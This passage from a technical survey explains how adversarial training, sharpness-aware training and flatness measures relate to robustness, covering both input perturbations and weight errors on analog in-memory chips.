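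The attack results confirm that the loss surface became straighter. With perturbations limited to 4 levels, half the usual limit, the original network kept 38.0 percent accuracy against the one-step attack but only 0.2 percent against 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, it kept 61.0 and 56.9 percent. On a nearly straight surface, the first gradient points in roughly the right direction, so further steps help the attacker little.

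Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also prove a link from curvature to robustness, assuming that the loss is locally quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the answer, ‖g‖ the length of the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue. The smallest successful change then has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this distance is 1 when the curvature is close to zero, 0.5 when it is 4 and 0.33 when it is 12. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the sharpest direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the sharpest direction was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

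How much the surface straightens depends on how strong the training attack is. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) measure local linearity with γ, the largest gap anywhere within the perturbation budget between the actual loss and the gradient's linear prediction. When they trained with one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10 and the network's robust accuracy was zero. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46 percent. Training with too weak an attack can leave a rough surface that defeats only weak attacks. This is a particular danger in single-step training.

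### Penalizing curvature directly

Adversarial training may work because it lowers curvature, or the lower curvature may be only a side effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by penalizing curvature without training on attacked images. They took a short step along the signs of the gradient and penalized the squared change in the gradient. Measuring curvature along random directions would weigh all 3,072 directions equally, which is wasteful when the loss is sharply curved along only a few.

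Two conventionally trained networks had zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget. Twenty epochs of training with the curvature penalty raised this to 36.3 percent for a ResNet-18 and 41.4 percent for a wider network, compared with 43.7 and 45.8 percent for adversarial training. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested the penalty-trained networks with the stronger AutoAttack and measured 33.7 and 38.5 percent. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 44.0 percent in the same test. Most of the penalty's gain therefore remained under the stronger attack, and lower curvature seems to be a large part of the cause.

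Qin and colleagues came closer with a different penalty. For each image, they search the budget for the point where the straight-line prediction is most wrong, then penalize both the error there and the change in loss that the gradient predicts. They compared the methods on one architecture, under their strongest attack:

| Training (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
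| Curvature penalty | 84.5% | 45.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 49.8% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.3% | 52.8% |

Croce and Hein's retest left the last figure unchanged. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the linearity penalty gave 47.0 percent robust accuracy, compared with 39.7 percent for adversarial training, but these results came from only 1,000 test images and a weaker set of attacks. At 16/255, both methods had about 6 percent robust accuracy, and clean accuracy was 13 points lower with the penalty than with adversarial training.

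A penalty on departures from straightness also limits steepness where the loss is already low. A loss can never be negative, and on a steep, straight surface a step downhill from a low loss would take it below zero. The slope term ε‖g‖₁ is therefore at most L(x) + γ, so the highest loss within the budget is at most 2(L(x) + γ). The linear classifier above is consistent with this bound because its logistic loss bends sharply between outputs of 2 and −2.8, even though the output itself is straight. Qin and colleagues derived related bounds and found that the linearity term alone gives robustness, although adding the slope term helped on ImageNet.

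*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses a more recent penalty that limits the curvature of the whole network at every input, so it does not need to measure the surface around each image. If no layer can amplify a change in its input, this limit is the sum of the layers' own limits, which is easy to compute during training.

### A rougher surface to descend

Training on worst-case perturbations makes the finished network's loss smoother as a function of the input, but it makes the training loss rougher as a function of the weights. In the two-weight network, let p be the product ab, and let the attacker shift the input, 1, by up to 0.1. The worst-case loss is (|p − 1| + 0.1|p|)². Its minimum is at p = 1, like that of the ordinary loss, but the slope there jumps from −0.18 to 0.22 because the worst input switches from 0.9 to 1.1. Gradient descent with a fixed step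 size keeps jumping back and forth across this kink. With random noise on the input, the loss is (p − 1)² + σ²p², which is smooth everywhere.

Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, even if the ordinary loss is smooth, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make the gradient of the worst-case loss jump by up to 2εK, where ε is the perturbation budget and K is the rate at which the weight gradient changes with the input. A larger budget therefore permits larger jumps, whereas more noise in Gaussian blurring makes the gradient change more slowly.

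The shape of the logistic loss is another cause. The loss is nearly flat for confident correct answers and bends most where the output is close to zero. At a margin of 4, its curvature with respect to the output is 0.018. An attack that cuts the margin to 2 raises the curvature about sixfold, to 0.105. Liu and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression with the size of the weights held fixed, the curvature over the weights rises with ε in every direction, as long as the attack does not turn correct answers into wrong ones.

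Liu and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 agree. The 20 largest eigenvalues of the worst-case loss's Hessian with respect to the weights rose consistently with the perturbation budget. With a large budget, training was slow to leave its starting region, and its gradients were still far from zero at the end. They also moved trained weights a short way forwards and backwards along the sharpest direction and attacked both resulting networks. The two attacks were much less alike than when the weights were moved the same way along a random direction, as one would expect if sudden switches between attacks cause the roughness.

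Starting training with a perturbation budget of zero and raising it gradually helps somewhat. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.4, this cut the error under the strongest attack tested from 19.6 to about 17 percent. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the error under one strong attack fell from 57.3 to 55.7 percent, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different surfaces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fix the finished network's weights and vary the input, while Liu and colleagues vary the weights and let the attacker choose a new input each time. The linear classifier has both properties. Its output is linear in the pixels, but its worst-case loss has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero, because the attacker reverses the change to that pixel there. Neither finding concerns the ordinary loss as a function of the weights, which is the surface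 that matters for errors on a chip.

### A shorter decision boundary

Recent theory describes the smoothing in terms of the decision boundary, the border between inputs that receive different answers. An attacker succeeds on every input the network already gets wrong, and on every correctly classified input in the strip within ε of the boundary. Robust error is therefore ordinary error plus the share of all inputs that are correctly classified but lie in this strip. A boundary with many folds has a longer strip than a straight one, so adversarial training penalizes folds.

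This could pull the boundary far from the most accurate one. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a limit on how far it moves, for two classes and a classifier that can take any shape. If the most accurate boundary is smooth, adversarial training moves it by at most a constant times ε. If it has corners, which the penalty tends to round off, the limit is a constant times √ε. Two of the same researchers had earlier proved a limit proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, that factor is 0.999, compared with 0.18 for √ε, so the earlier limit hardly shrinks as ε does.

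The result assumes unlimited data. For a finite sample, the result from Morris and colleagues requires at least on the order of ε^(−1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10, that number has more than 6,900 digits. The theorem therefore shows that robustness need not move the boundary far in principle, but we cannot use it to predict how much accuracy a real image classifier will lose.

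## What flatness measures and when it implies robustness

A loss surface can be flat in ways that do not make the network robust. Rescaling the weights changes the common measures of flatness even when the network still computes the same function. These measures also describe one weight change shared by all images, whereas an attacker chooses a new disturbance for each image. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that among adversarially trained networks, those with flatter loss surfaces keep more of their robustness on new images.

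### Four measures

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures curvature in the sharpest direction, but not how many other directions are nearly as sharp. The trace adds up the curvature in all directions, so a large trace can come from one very sharp direction or from many moderately sharp ones. Both describe the surface only at the trained weights, so they don't account for a steep change in the loss a short distance away.

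A third measure is the largest rise in loss within a given radius of the weights. It can detect a cliff, but it requires a search for the worst point, and a poor search makes the surface look flatter than it is. The fourth is the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise. A few random draws are enough to estimate it well, but it barely changes if the loss rises sharply in only one direction.

### The same network, fifty times sharper

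Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) object in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that all such measures depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The rescaling described earlier, which multiplies one layer's weights by 10 and divides the next layer's by 10, can change these measures without changing what a ReLU network computes.

A two-layer ReLU network can compute the absolute value of a number using two hidden units with weights 1 and −1 and an output layer that adds their results with weights of 1. An input of 1 activates only the first unit, an input of −1 activates only the second, and the output is 1 both times. If these two inputs are the training data and both targets are 1, the average squared error is zero. After rescaling, the hidden weights are 10 and −10 and the output weights are both 0.1.

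| Measure | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100 |
| Trace | 4 | 200 |
| Largest rise in loss within radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Average rise, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| Average rise, noise of 10 percent of each weight | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The curvature over the first layer's weights has fallen by a factor of 100, and the curvature over the second layer's has risen by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with nonzero curvature in a ReLU network has an equivalent minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can sharpen many directions at once. Another proposed measure of flatness, the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low, is infinite for every minimum, so it cannot distinguish between them.

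The problem also appears in trained networks. Stutz and colleagues scaled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 up and down by a factor of two. Its largest eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505 when they scaled it up and rose to 7,936 when they scaled it down, but its robustness stayed the same.

Dinh and colleagues add that the slope over the inputs depends on how the inputs are preprocessed. This dependence matters less for attacks, because a perturbation budget such as 8/255 fixes the units.

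### Measuring flatness relative to the weights

The usual fix is to scale the disturbance with the weights, as in the last row of the table. Stutz and colleagues let each layer's weights change by up to a fixed fraction of their norm, and their measure gives the same value for all three versions of the ResNet-18. A relative measure also suits analog chips, where the size of the errors depends on the largest weight in a column.

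*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) instead corrects the curvature itself. For a layer with a single output, it defines relative flatness as ‖w‖² tr(H), the squared length of the layer's weights times the trace of its Hessian. Despite its name, this quantity is small when the surface is flat. Rescaling the absolute-value network cuts the squared length in its output layer from 2 to 0.02 and raises the trace from 2 to 200, so the product stays at 4.

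Across 110 trained versions of LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, relative flatness correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss than the trace and three other measures did. One of those three, the Fisher-Rao norm, is also invariant to rescaling, yet it had the weakest correlation. So although a useful measure must be invariant to rescaling, this requirement is not enough to choose between measures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) similarly notes that invariant measures differ greatly in how well they capture the spread of the eigenvalues.

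### From weight changes to input changes

Even a good measure of flatness over the weights concerns weights, while an attacker changes inputs. In a linear layer with weights W and input x, a weight change ΔW and an input change δ have the same effect on the output when

ΔW·x = W·δ.

For any input change δ and any nonzero input x, the smallest weight change that has the same effect on the output Wx is ΔW = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖². Relative to W, it is never larger than δ is relative to x. For example, let W = (2, −1), x = (3, 4) and δ = (0.1, −0.1). Adding δ to x raises the output from 2 to 2.3, and so does adding ΔW = (0.036, 0.048) to W. The input change is 2.8 percent of the length of x, and the weight change is 2.7 percent of the length of W.

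This proves, for one such layer and one input x, that if no weight change of up to 3 percent raises the loss on x much, then no change to x of up to 3 percent does either. The proof also holds for the first layer of a deeper network, however many layers follow.

It does not settle the matter for a real classifier, partly because ΔW depends on x. An attack on 1,000 images corresponds to 1,000 different weight changes, but flatness measures apply one change to all images and average the loss. In a training set of 50,000 images, a weight change that raises the loss by 10 on one image and leaves it unchanged on the rest raises the average by only 0.0002.

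Convolutional layers cause another difficulty because they apply the same few weights at every position in an image. The first layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 1,728 weights, but an image has 3,072 values, so almost no attack has an exactly matching weight change. In later layers the identity applies to the activations, and a 1 percent change in the pixels may cause a far larger change in those.

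Average flatness is also a poor guide to how much the loss rises in the worst direction. Petzka and colleagues use the identity to show that, at a minimum of the loss, moving a layer's m input features by a fraction δ in a random direction raises the loss by about δ²/(2m) times the relative flatness. An attacker can choose the sharpest direction, where the rise can be up to m times as large.

### Robust overfitting and adversarial weight perturbation

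The best evidence for a link between flatness and robustness comes from a weakness of adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that long training leads to robust overfitting, in which networks become less robust on new images even as they become more robust on the training images. On CIFAR-10, the error under attack fell to 43.2 percent soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7 to 85.5 percent. Stopping early made plain adversarial training as robust as TRADES, a newer method whose reported advantage also came from an early checkpoint.

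Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and measured how the loss on attacked images changed as they moved the weights. Until epoch 103, when robustness on test images peaked, the loss surface was very flat and the gap between training and test robustness was small. After that, the surface became sharper as the gap widened, and the network ended with 84 percent robust accuracy on training images and 43 percent on test images.

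*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* proposes a method, adversarial weight perturbation, that flattens the loss surface directly. For each batch, the training program attacks the images with PGD and then takes a SAM step on the average loss of the attacked images. In that step, it moves each layer's weights uphill by up to a fixed fraction of their norm, such as 0.5 percent.

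With a 1 percent shift, the ResNet-18 finished training with 54.7 percent robust accuracy instead of 44.4 percent. Most of this gain came from avoiding overfitting. When Wu and colleagues compared the best epochs, using a 0.5 percent shift, robust accuracy rose only from 52.8 to 55.4 percent. It rose from 52.6 to 54.0 percent on a larger network under AutoAttack.

Random weight shifts worked much less well than adversarial ones. To flatten the surface equally, they had to be as large as the weights, or 200 times the adversarial shift. Shifts that large made the network hard to train, so robustness fell although the surface was flatter. Adversarial shifts could also be too large. A shift of 2 percent of the weights' size gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but lower robust accuracy.

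Stutz and colleagues measured the link between flatness and robustness across many variants of adversarial training, instead of judging it from plots. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in loss on attacked images when each layer's weights shift randomly by up to half their length, with the attacks recomputed after each shift. It correlated with the loss on attacked test images at 0.85. A worst-case version, with shifts of up to 0.075 percent, correlated at only 0.54, and the largest eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness. The worst-case measure is more sensitive to the chosen radius, which may explain part of the difference.

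Wu and colleagues' theory also supports average flatness over worst-case flatness. It puts an upper bound on a network's expected error under attack when Gaussian noise is added to its weights. The bound depends on the robust training error, the average rise in loss under that noise, and a term that shrinks with more data. The worst-case rise enters the bound only because it is at least as large as the average rise.

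Flatness is a good sign that a network has not overfitted, but a much weaker sign of how robust it can become. Stutz and colleagues grouped their models by robustness. The most robust group had an average error of 54.3 percent under attack and a flatness value of 0.40, where lower is flatter. The least robust group had an error of 61.0 percent and a flatness value of 1.21. With early stopping, the errors were 53.6 and 54.4 percent, so nearly all of the difference in error had arisen late in training.

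The correlation also involves the flatness of the loss on attacked images. Stutz and colleagues warn against expecting the flatness of the loss on unattacked images to track robustness to attacks.

### Landscape pictures

Papers often support claims about flatness by plotting the loss along one or two directions through the trained weights. Wu and colleagues scaled each direction to the size of the weights, generated new attacks on the images at every point, and checked that ten random directions gave similar curves. Earlier researchers had reused attacks made for the original weights, which understates the loss elsewhere, and had failed to find the expected link between flatness and robustness.

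Plots of the loss surface can still be a misleading guide to robustness. Stutz and colleagues found that using smaller batches or the Adam optimizer made networks more robust, even though their loss curves looked less flat. Networks trained with adversarial weight perturbation looked flat in random directions but very sharp in adversarial ones.

Plotting the loss along two random directions instead of one hardly helps, because a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. If one direction had a curvature of 1,990 and all the others had none, a random direction would have a curvature of about 0.0002 on average. A flat plot along random directions is therefore weak evidence that the surface is flat on average and no evidence that the worst direction is flat. A sharp plot is more informative, because random directions seldom show sharpness unless many directions are sharp.

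### Can flatness certify robustness?

A certificate is a proven radius within which no disturbance raises the loss by more than a stated amount. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive one from the flatness of the last layer. Their argument has four steps:

1. The earlier layers turn an input change of length δ into a change of at most Lδ in the features that enter the last layer. If the features have length at least r, their relative change is at most Lδ/r.
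2. By the linear-layer identity, this has the same effect as an equally large relative change in the last layer's weights.
3. The loss therefore rises by at most a slope term, plus ½(Lδ/r)² times the relative sharpness κ, plus a small cubic term.
4. At a minimum the slope is zero, which leaves only the curvature and the cubic term.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that step 4 is wrong. Training minimizes the average loss, so the slopes of individual examples cancel without each being zero. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss on an example labelled 1 by 0.00232, but the formula's limit on the rise is 0.000011, which is more than 210 times too small. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the formula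 certifies a radius of 0.030, although a move of 0.01 already raises the loss by more than the tolerance.

The slope still matters when a network fits every example almost perfectly. As the probability p of the right answer approaches 1, the slope and the curvature both shrink in proportion to 1 − p, so the slope dominates for small changes. Opazo confirmed this on five ResNets and 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images. When the features moved by 0.1 percent in the steepest direction, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case, and the slope term, which the curvature term leaves out, was typically about 11 times as large.

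A second flaw, similar to the rescaling objection, is that adding the same numbers to every class's weights in the last layer can make κ arbitrarily large without changing the predicted probabilities. This affects the simplified upper bound on relative flatness that Walter and colleagues use, but not the exact measure. In ordinary trained networks the effect was small, about 10 percent at first and less later in training. By itself, the flaw would not make the certificate false, but the certificate would differ between sets of weights that give the same predictions.

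Opazo repairs the bound by keeping the slope. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors, then a feature change d satisfies

rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖‖d‖ + (D²/8)‖d‖².

In the counterexample, this cuts the certified radius from 0.030 to about 0.0004. The bound holds for any change to the features, but it covers changes to the pixels only if someone can also limit how much the earlier layers amplify them. It is close to exact for tiny changes and loose for larger ones. For changes of 1 percent of the features' length, the bound was typically 38 times the actual rise. The guarantee now comes from the slope and the spacing of the classes and no longer depends on how flat the surface is at the trained weights.

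Walter and colleagues themselves conclude that flatness protects only a small neighbourhood, for a reason that Opazo's correction does not affect. Their κ is

κ = ‖w‖² ‖φ‖² Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ),

where φ stands for the features and ŷⱼ for the predicted probability of class j. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.02 when it is 99 percent confident, whether its answer is right or wrong. Along a PGD attack, κ rose to a peak near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong answer. Successful attacks therefore often end in very flat regions.

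In another experiment, they multiplied the last layer's weights by up to 50, which makes the network more confident and lowers κ. The loss then stayed flat further along a mild attack before rising abruptly. Multiplying all outputs by the same number does not change which one is largest, so the network still misclassifies the same inputs, and the added flatness does not improve robust accuracy.

### Flat minima from data augmentation

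Yoo and Yoon apply their correspondence between changes to the input and changes to the weights to data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of each image. They assume that the copies can fall anywhere within some distance of the original, as with Gaussian noise, and that the network reaches zero loss on all of them.

From this they prove that the sharpest solution for the augmented data is at least as flat as the sharpest solution for the original data. The comparison is weak because any network that fits the augmented data also fits the original data. Augmentation therefore only removes some of the possible solutions, and the sharpest one left cannot be sharper than before. The theorem does not show that training finds a flatter solution. It also assumes zero loss, which cross-entropy never reaches exactly.

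Another theorem bounds the error on new kinds of data, and the bound includes a term that falls as the augmentation covers a wider area. For a network with 11 million weights trained on 50,000 samples, that term is about 22 even if the weights range over a region only ten times as wide as the flat one. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no usable guarantee.

In practice, the theory implies that augmentations should help most when they produce many images close to the originals, which is easier to test. On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon found many such images with AugMix, which blends altered copies into the original, and almost none with two methods that use neural networks to restyle images. They report that augmentations with good coverage near the original tended to improve robustness more consistently across image corruptions, attacks and changes of domain. This fits the theory,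 but the methods also differ in how they alter images, so coverage may not be the cause.

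## Vision and speech networks on analog chips

Analog chips are a fairer test of flatness over the weights than adversarial attacks are, because a wrongly stored weight stays the same for every image, as flatness measures assume. Chip errors are also mostly random, so average flatness is the relevant kind. In simulations, retraining image and speech networks with chip errors restores most of the accuracy they lose to those errors. Flatness may explain only part of this recovery, because retraining also makes the errors smaller.

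### How a crossbar multiplies and what goes wrong

Engineers call the memory array of an analog chip a crossbar, because a row wire and a column wire cross at every cell. Rasch and colleagues simulate crossbars of 512 rows and 512 columns, built from phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. A converter clips each input to a fixed range and rounds it to 8 bits before it becomes a voltage. The currents in each column then add up, as described earlier. Positive and negative weights sit in separate cells, and the chip subtracts the negative currents. A second converter clips and rounds each column's total. Digital circuits then multiply the total by a scale factor, because the weights in each column are normally scaled so that the largest has the highest conductance.

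Errors enter at every step. Rasch and colleagues took the memory errors from measurements of real devices and chose plausible values for the circuits:

| Error | Cause | When it changes | Size in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Cells miss their target conductance | Only when the chip rewrites the weight | Standard deviation of 1 to 4 percent of the highest conductance |
| Drift | The material relaxes after programming | Fast at first, then ever more slowly | About 23 percent of the conductance after an hour, 51 percent after a year |
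| Short-term read noise | Electrical fluctuations in the cells | At every multiplication | Up to about 2 percent of the highest conductance |
| Converter limits | Rounding and clipping | Fixed rule | 8 bits; ten full inputs on ten of the largest weights reach the output limit |
| Output noise | Noise in the circuits | At every multiplication | Half a step of the output converter |
| Voltage drop | Resistance of the wires | With the inputs and weights | 0.35 ohms between neighbouring cells |

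The drift figures are for a typical cell with a large conductance. After t seconds, a cell keeps a fraction ((t + 20)/20)^(−ν) of its conductance, where ν is about 0.05. The chip can correct the average loss by running known inputs just after programming and again before use, then scaling up the outputs. This can't correct differences between cells, because cells with exponents of 0.04 and 0.06 keep 57 and 42 percent of their conductance after a year, and no single scaling factor restores both.

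Before drift, the combined error in the result of a typical multiplication is about 15 percent. Rounding the weights or inputs to 4 bits has a similar effect.

### Eleven networks on a simulated chip

Rasch and colleagues put 11 trained networks on this simulated chip in two ways. Direct mapping keeps the trained weights and adjusts only digital settings, such as the scale factors. Hardware-aware retraining trains the weights further with simulated errors in the forward pass. It draws new weight errors for every batch, raises their strength over several epochs, and clips the weights to the range the cells can store.

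Six of the networks classify images, three are recurrent networks that process speech or text one step at a time, and two are transformers. The table shows test errors, in percent, for the first nine:

| Network and task | Software | Direct, 1 hour | Retrained, 1 hour | Direct, 1 year | Retrained, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 5.80 | 13.14 | 6.99 | 18.49 | 8.55 |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | 20.00 | 25.11 | 19.78 | 30.58 | 21.12 |
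| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30.50 | 37.98 | 31.59 | 47.61 | 33.43 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.87 | 36.51 | 24.83 | 46.25 | 27.21 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 25.57 | 35.59 | 26.96 | 53.73 | 30.85 |
| WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 21.53 | 34.14 | 23.76 | 46.54 | 26.71 |
| LSTM, speech | 14.05 | 15.43 | 14.24 | 14.78 | 14.42 |
| LSTM, next word | 72.90 | 73.11 | 73.00 | 73.52 | 73.10 |
| RNN-T, speech | 11.80 | 12.33 | 12.36 | 12.86 | 12.78 |

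To compare tasks, Rasch and colleagues measure how much of its advantage over random guessing each network keeps. ResNet-18 has an error of 30.50 percent in software, compared with 99.9 percent for guessing. The retrained network has an error of 31.59 percent, so it loses 1.6 percent of that advantage and keeps 98.4 percent. Across all 11 networks, retraining cut the average loss of advantage after one hour from 11.3 to 1.1 percent.

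After retraining, five networks were within 1 percent of their software versions: WideResNet-16, the transformer BERT and all three recurrent networks. Two of the recurrent networks, the next-word LSTM and the RNN-T, had already met that limit with direct mapping, so retraining brought only three networks within it. For two of those three, WideResNet-16 and the speech LSTM, retraining also used the original network's outputs as targets, which may account for part of the gain.

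The speech LSTM shows that random errors are not always the main problem. With direct mapping, its error fell from 21.40 percent one second after programming to 15.43 percent an hour later, because drift had shrunk the weights and the outputs fitted better into the converter's range. Retraining brought the error down to 14.24 percent at both times.

The apparent benefit of retraining also depends on how well the network fits the chip without retraining. In a preprint of the study, Rasch and colleagues clipped outlying weights before direct mapping. After one hour, ResNet-18 had an error of 47.91 percent when mapped directly and 32.21 percent when retrained, a gain of 15.7 points. The final version drops the clipping, and the gain is 6.4 points. Neither mapping is the better baseline for every network, since the directly mapped ResNet-50 had a lower error in the preprint (32.51 percent) than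 in the final version (36.51 percent).

All these results come from simulation. Rasch and colleagues cite an experiment on a real chip in which similar training greatly improved a small image classifier, but they leave open whether the results for large networks will hold on hardware.

### Where errors do the most harm

Errors in a layer's inputs and outputs reduce the retrained networks' accuracy more than comparable errors in the weights do. This is probably because a weight error is multiplied by the input, so it has little effect when the inputs are small and none when they are zero, while output noise stays the same size however weak the signal is. Flatness over the weights concerns only weight errors, which are the less harmful kind.

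Image classifiers were the most sensitive networks. Raising the memory noise to 1.2 times its measured level lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by another 1 percent, while the next-word LSTM tolerated 3.3 times the measured level. Voltage drop mattered little and could rise about tenfold in the simulation, though Rasch and colleagues advise a smaller margin because their model uses average currents instead of momentary ones. Broken cells did more harm when stuck at a high conductance. Even the least robust network tolerated 0.42 percent of cells stuck at zero, but 0.05 percent stuck at the maximum or at a random value noticeably harmed some large image classifiers.

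A few layers cause much of the remaining accuracy loss. ResNet-50 came within 1 percent of its software accuracy when Rasch and colleagues removed the memory errors from layers holding 2 percent of its weights. ResNet-18 came as close when they did the same for layers holding 6.4 percent of its weights. WideResNet-50 stayed about 2 percent short even without any memory errors because of noise in the circuits, which more training against weight errors would not fix.

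### Attacking the weights during training

Random noise seldom hits the most damaging combination of weight errors. Büchel, Faber and Muir (2021), in *Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization*, search for that combination during training. They minimize

L(w) + β · KL(f(w), f(w*)),

where L is the ordinary loss, f(w) the network's predicted probabilities, w* the attacked weights, and KL a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The constant β sets how much robustness counts. For each batch, the training program

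1. starts from the current weights plus a small random change;
2. computes how the KL term changes with each attacked weight;
3. moves each attacked weight in the direction that raises the KL term, by a fixed fraction of the original weight's size;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3, keeping every weight within a set percentage of its original value;
5. updates the original weights to lower the whole expression.

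In step 5, the program accounts for how the attacked weights depend on the original ones. If an attack raises a positive weight by 10 percent, then increasing that weight by 1 increases its attacked version by 1.1. SAM instead treats the shift as a constant.

An adversarial attack on the weights lowers accuracy far more than random noise does. When Büchel and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network by changing each weight by up to 10 percent, its accuracy fell from 91.40 to 17.50 percent. Random changes of the same size lowered it only to 90.63 percent. A network trained against the attack had 91.97 percent accuracy normally and 78.41 percent under attack.

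For chips, protection against random errors matters more. Büchel and colleagues simulated mismatch, a fixed random error in each weight with a standard deviation proportional to the weight's size. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a network with about 500,000 weights that classifies pictures of clothing. Whenever they trained with noise, they used a noise level of 30 percent.

| Mismatch | Ordinary training | Noise | Attack | Noise and attack |
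|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.30 | 92.00 | 92.11 | 91.88 |
| 10% | 90.45 | 91.94 | 91.59 | 91.77 |
| 30% | 82.70 | 91.01 | 89.64 | 91.25 |
| 50% | 61.14 | 87.82 | 85.96 | 89.36 |
| 70% | 36.93 | 78.48 | 79.39 | 84.19 |

Noise alone gives most of the benefit. At 70 percent mismatch it adds 41.6 points, and adding the attack to the noise brings another 5.7. At 10 percent mismatch, adding the attack brings no gain. Which method helps more depends on the task. For a small recurrent network that recognizes spoken commands, accuracy at 70 percent mismatch was 40.7 percent with ordinary training, 49.2 percent with noise and 60.2 percent with the attack alone. For one that detects abnormal heartbeats, accuracy was 80.0 percent with noise and 70.1 percent with the attack alone.

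Büchel and colleagues attribute the robustness to a flatter loss surface. When they moved the weights along random directions and plotted the loss on test data, the curves were flattest for networks trained with the attack. However, they drew these directions from the same kind of distribution as the simulated mismatch, so one point on each curve is in effect a test at 20 percent mismatch that measures loss instead of accuracy. The plots therefore confirm that the networks are robust, but they are not independent evidence that flatness is the cause.

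The attack also helped against more realistic errors. On a simulated phase-change chip, a ResNet-32 trained with both noise and the attack kept more accuracy on CIFAR-10 over a simulated year than one trained with noise alone. Training time grows in proportion to the number of attack steps, but a single step gave good results.

### Sharpness-aware training without a chip model

Flatness would be most useful if it protected networks from unmodelled chip errors. To test this, Mordido and colleagues trained networks with SAM and two adaptive versions of it, including their own, SAMSON, without simulating any hardware. They then multiplied every weight by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation up to 0.4.

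All three methods kept more accuracy than ordinary training, and SAMSON usually kept the most. Unlike training with noise, they improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, rose from 75.4 percent with ordinary training to 76.8 with SAM and 77.6 with SAMSON. Robustness improved most when Mordido and colleagues also clipped the weights to a narrow range, such as −0.2 to 0.2, but clipping lowered clean accuracy. For a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on ImageNet for only ten epochs, the methods differed little except under strong noise.

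The study also offers better evidence for the flatness explanation than plots do. Mordido and colleagues measured sharpness as the rise in training loss under a worst-case weight shift, whereas the test used random noise. Among networks trained with the same kind of noise or clipping, the sharper ones lost more accuracy at the highest noise level.

Mordido and colleagues tried several sizes of weight shift for each method and reported the one with the best trade-off between clean and noisy accuracy. Making that choice requires some information about the chip, so the method still relied on some assumptions about the noise.

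SAM also helped much less against noise in the activations. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025) added noise between the layers of LeNet-5. SAM improved on ordinary training, but rounding the network to 4 bits helped more, and training with noise was clearly better than either. Flattening the loss surface over the weights gave limited protection against errors in the activations.

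### When the noise in use differs from the noise in training

*A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) argues that most hardware-aware training relies on rough models of particular hardware effects, and that these models give little insight into when training can compensate for an error. Drift is a useful test because training usually leaves it out. According to *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks*, this is because drift depends on time, which is hard to build into the loss.

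Rasch and colleagues also left it out, but retraining greatly reduced the damage from a year of drift. Their retrained ResNet-18 had an error of 33.43 percent after a year, compared with 47.61 percent for the directly mapped one. They chose the strength of training noise that worked best on average from one second to one year after programming, rather than simply matching it to the chip's programming error. For the next-word LSTM, the chosen strength was five times the measured programming error.

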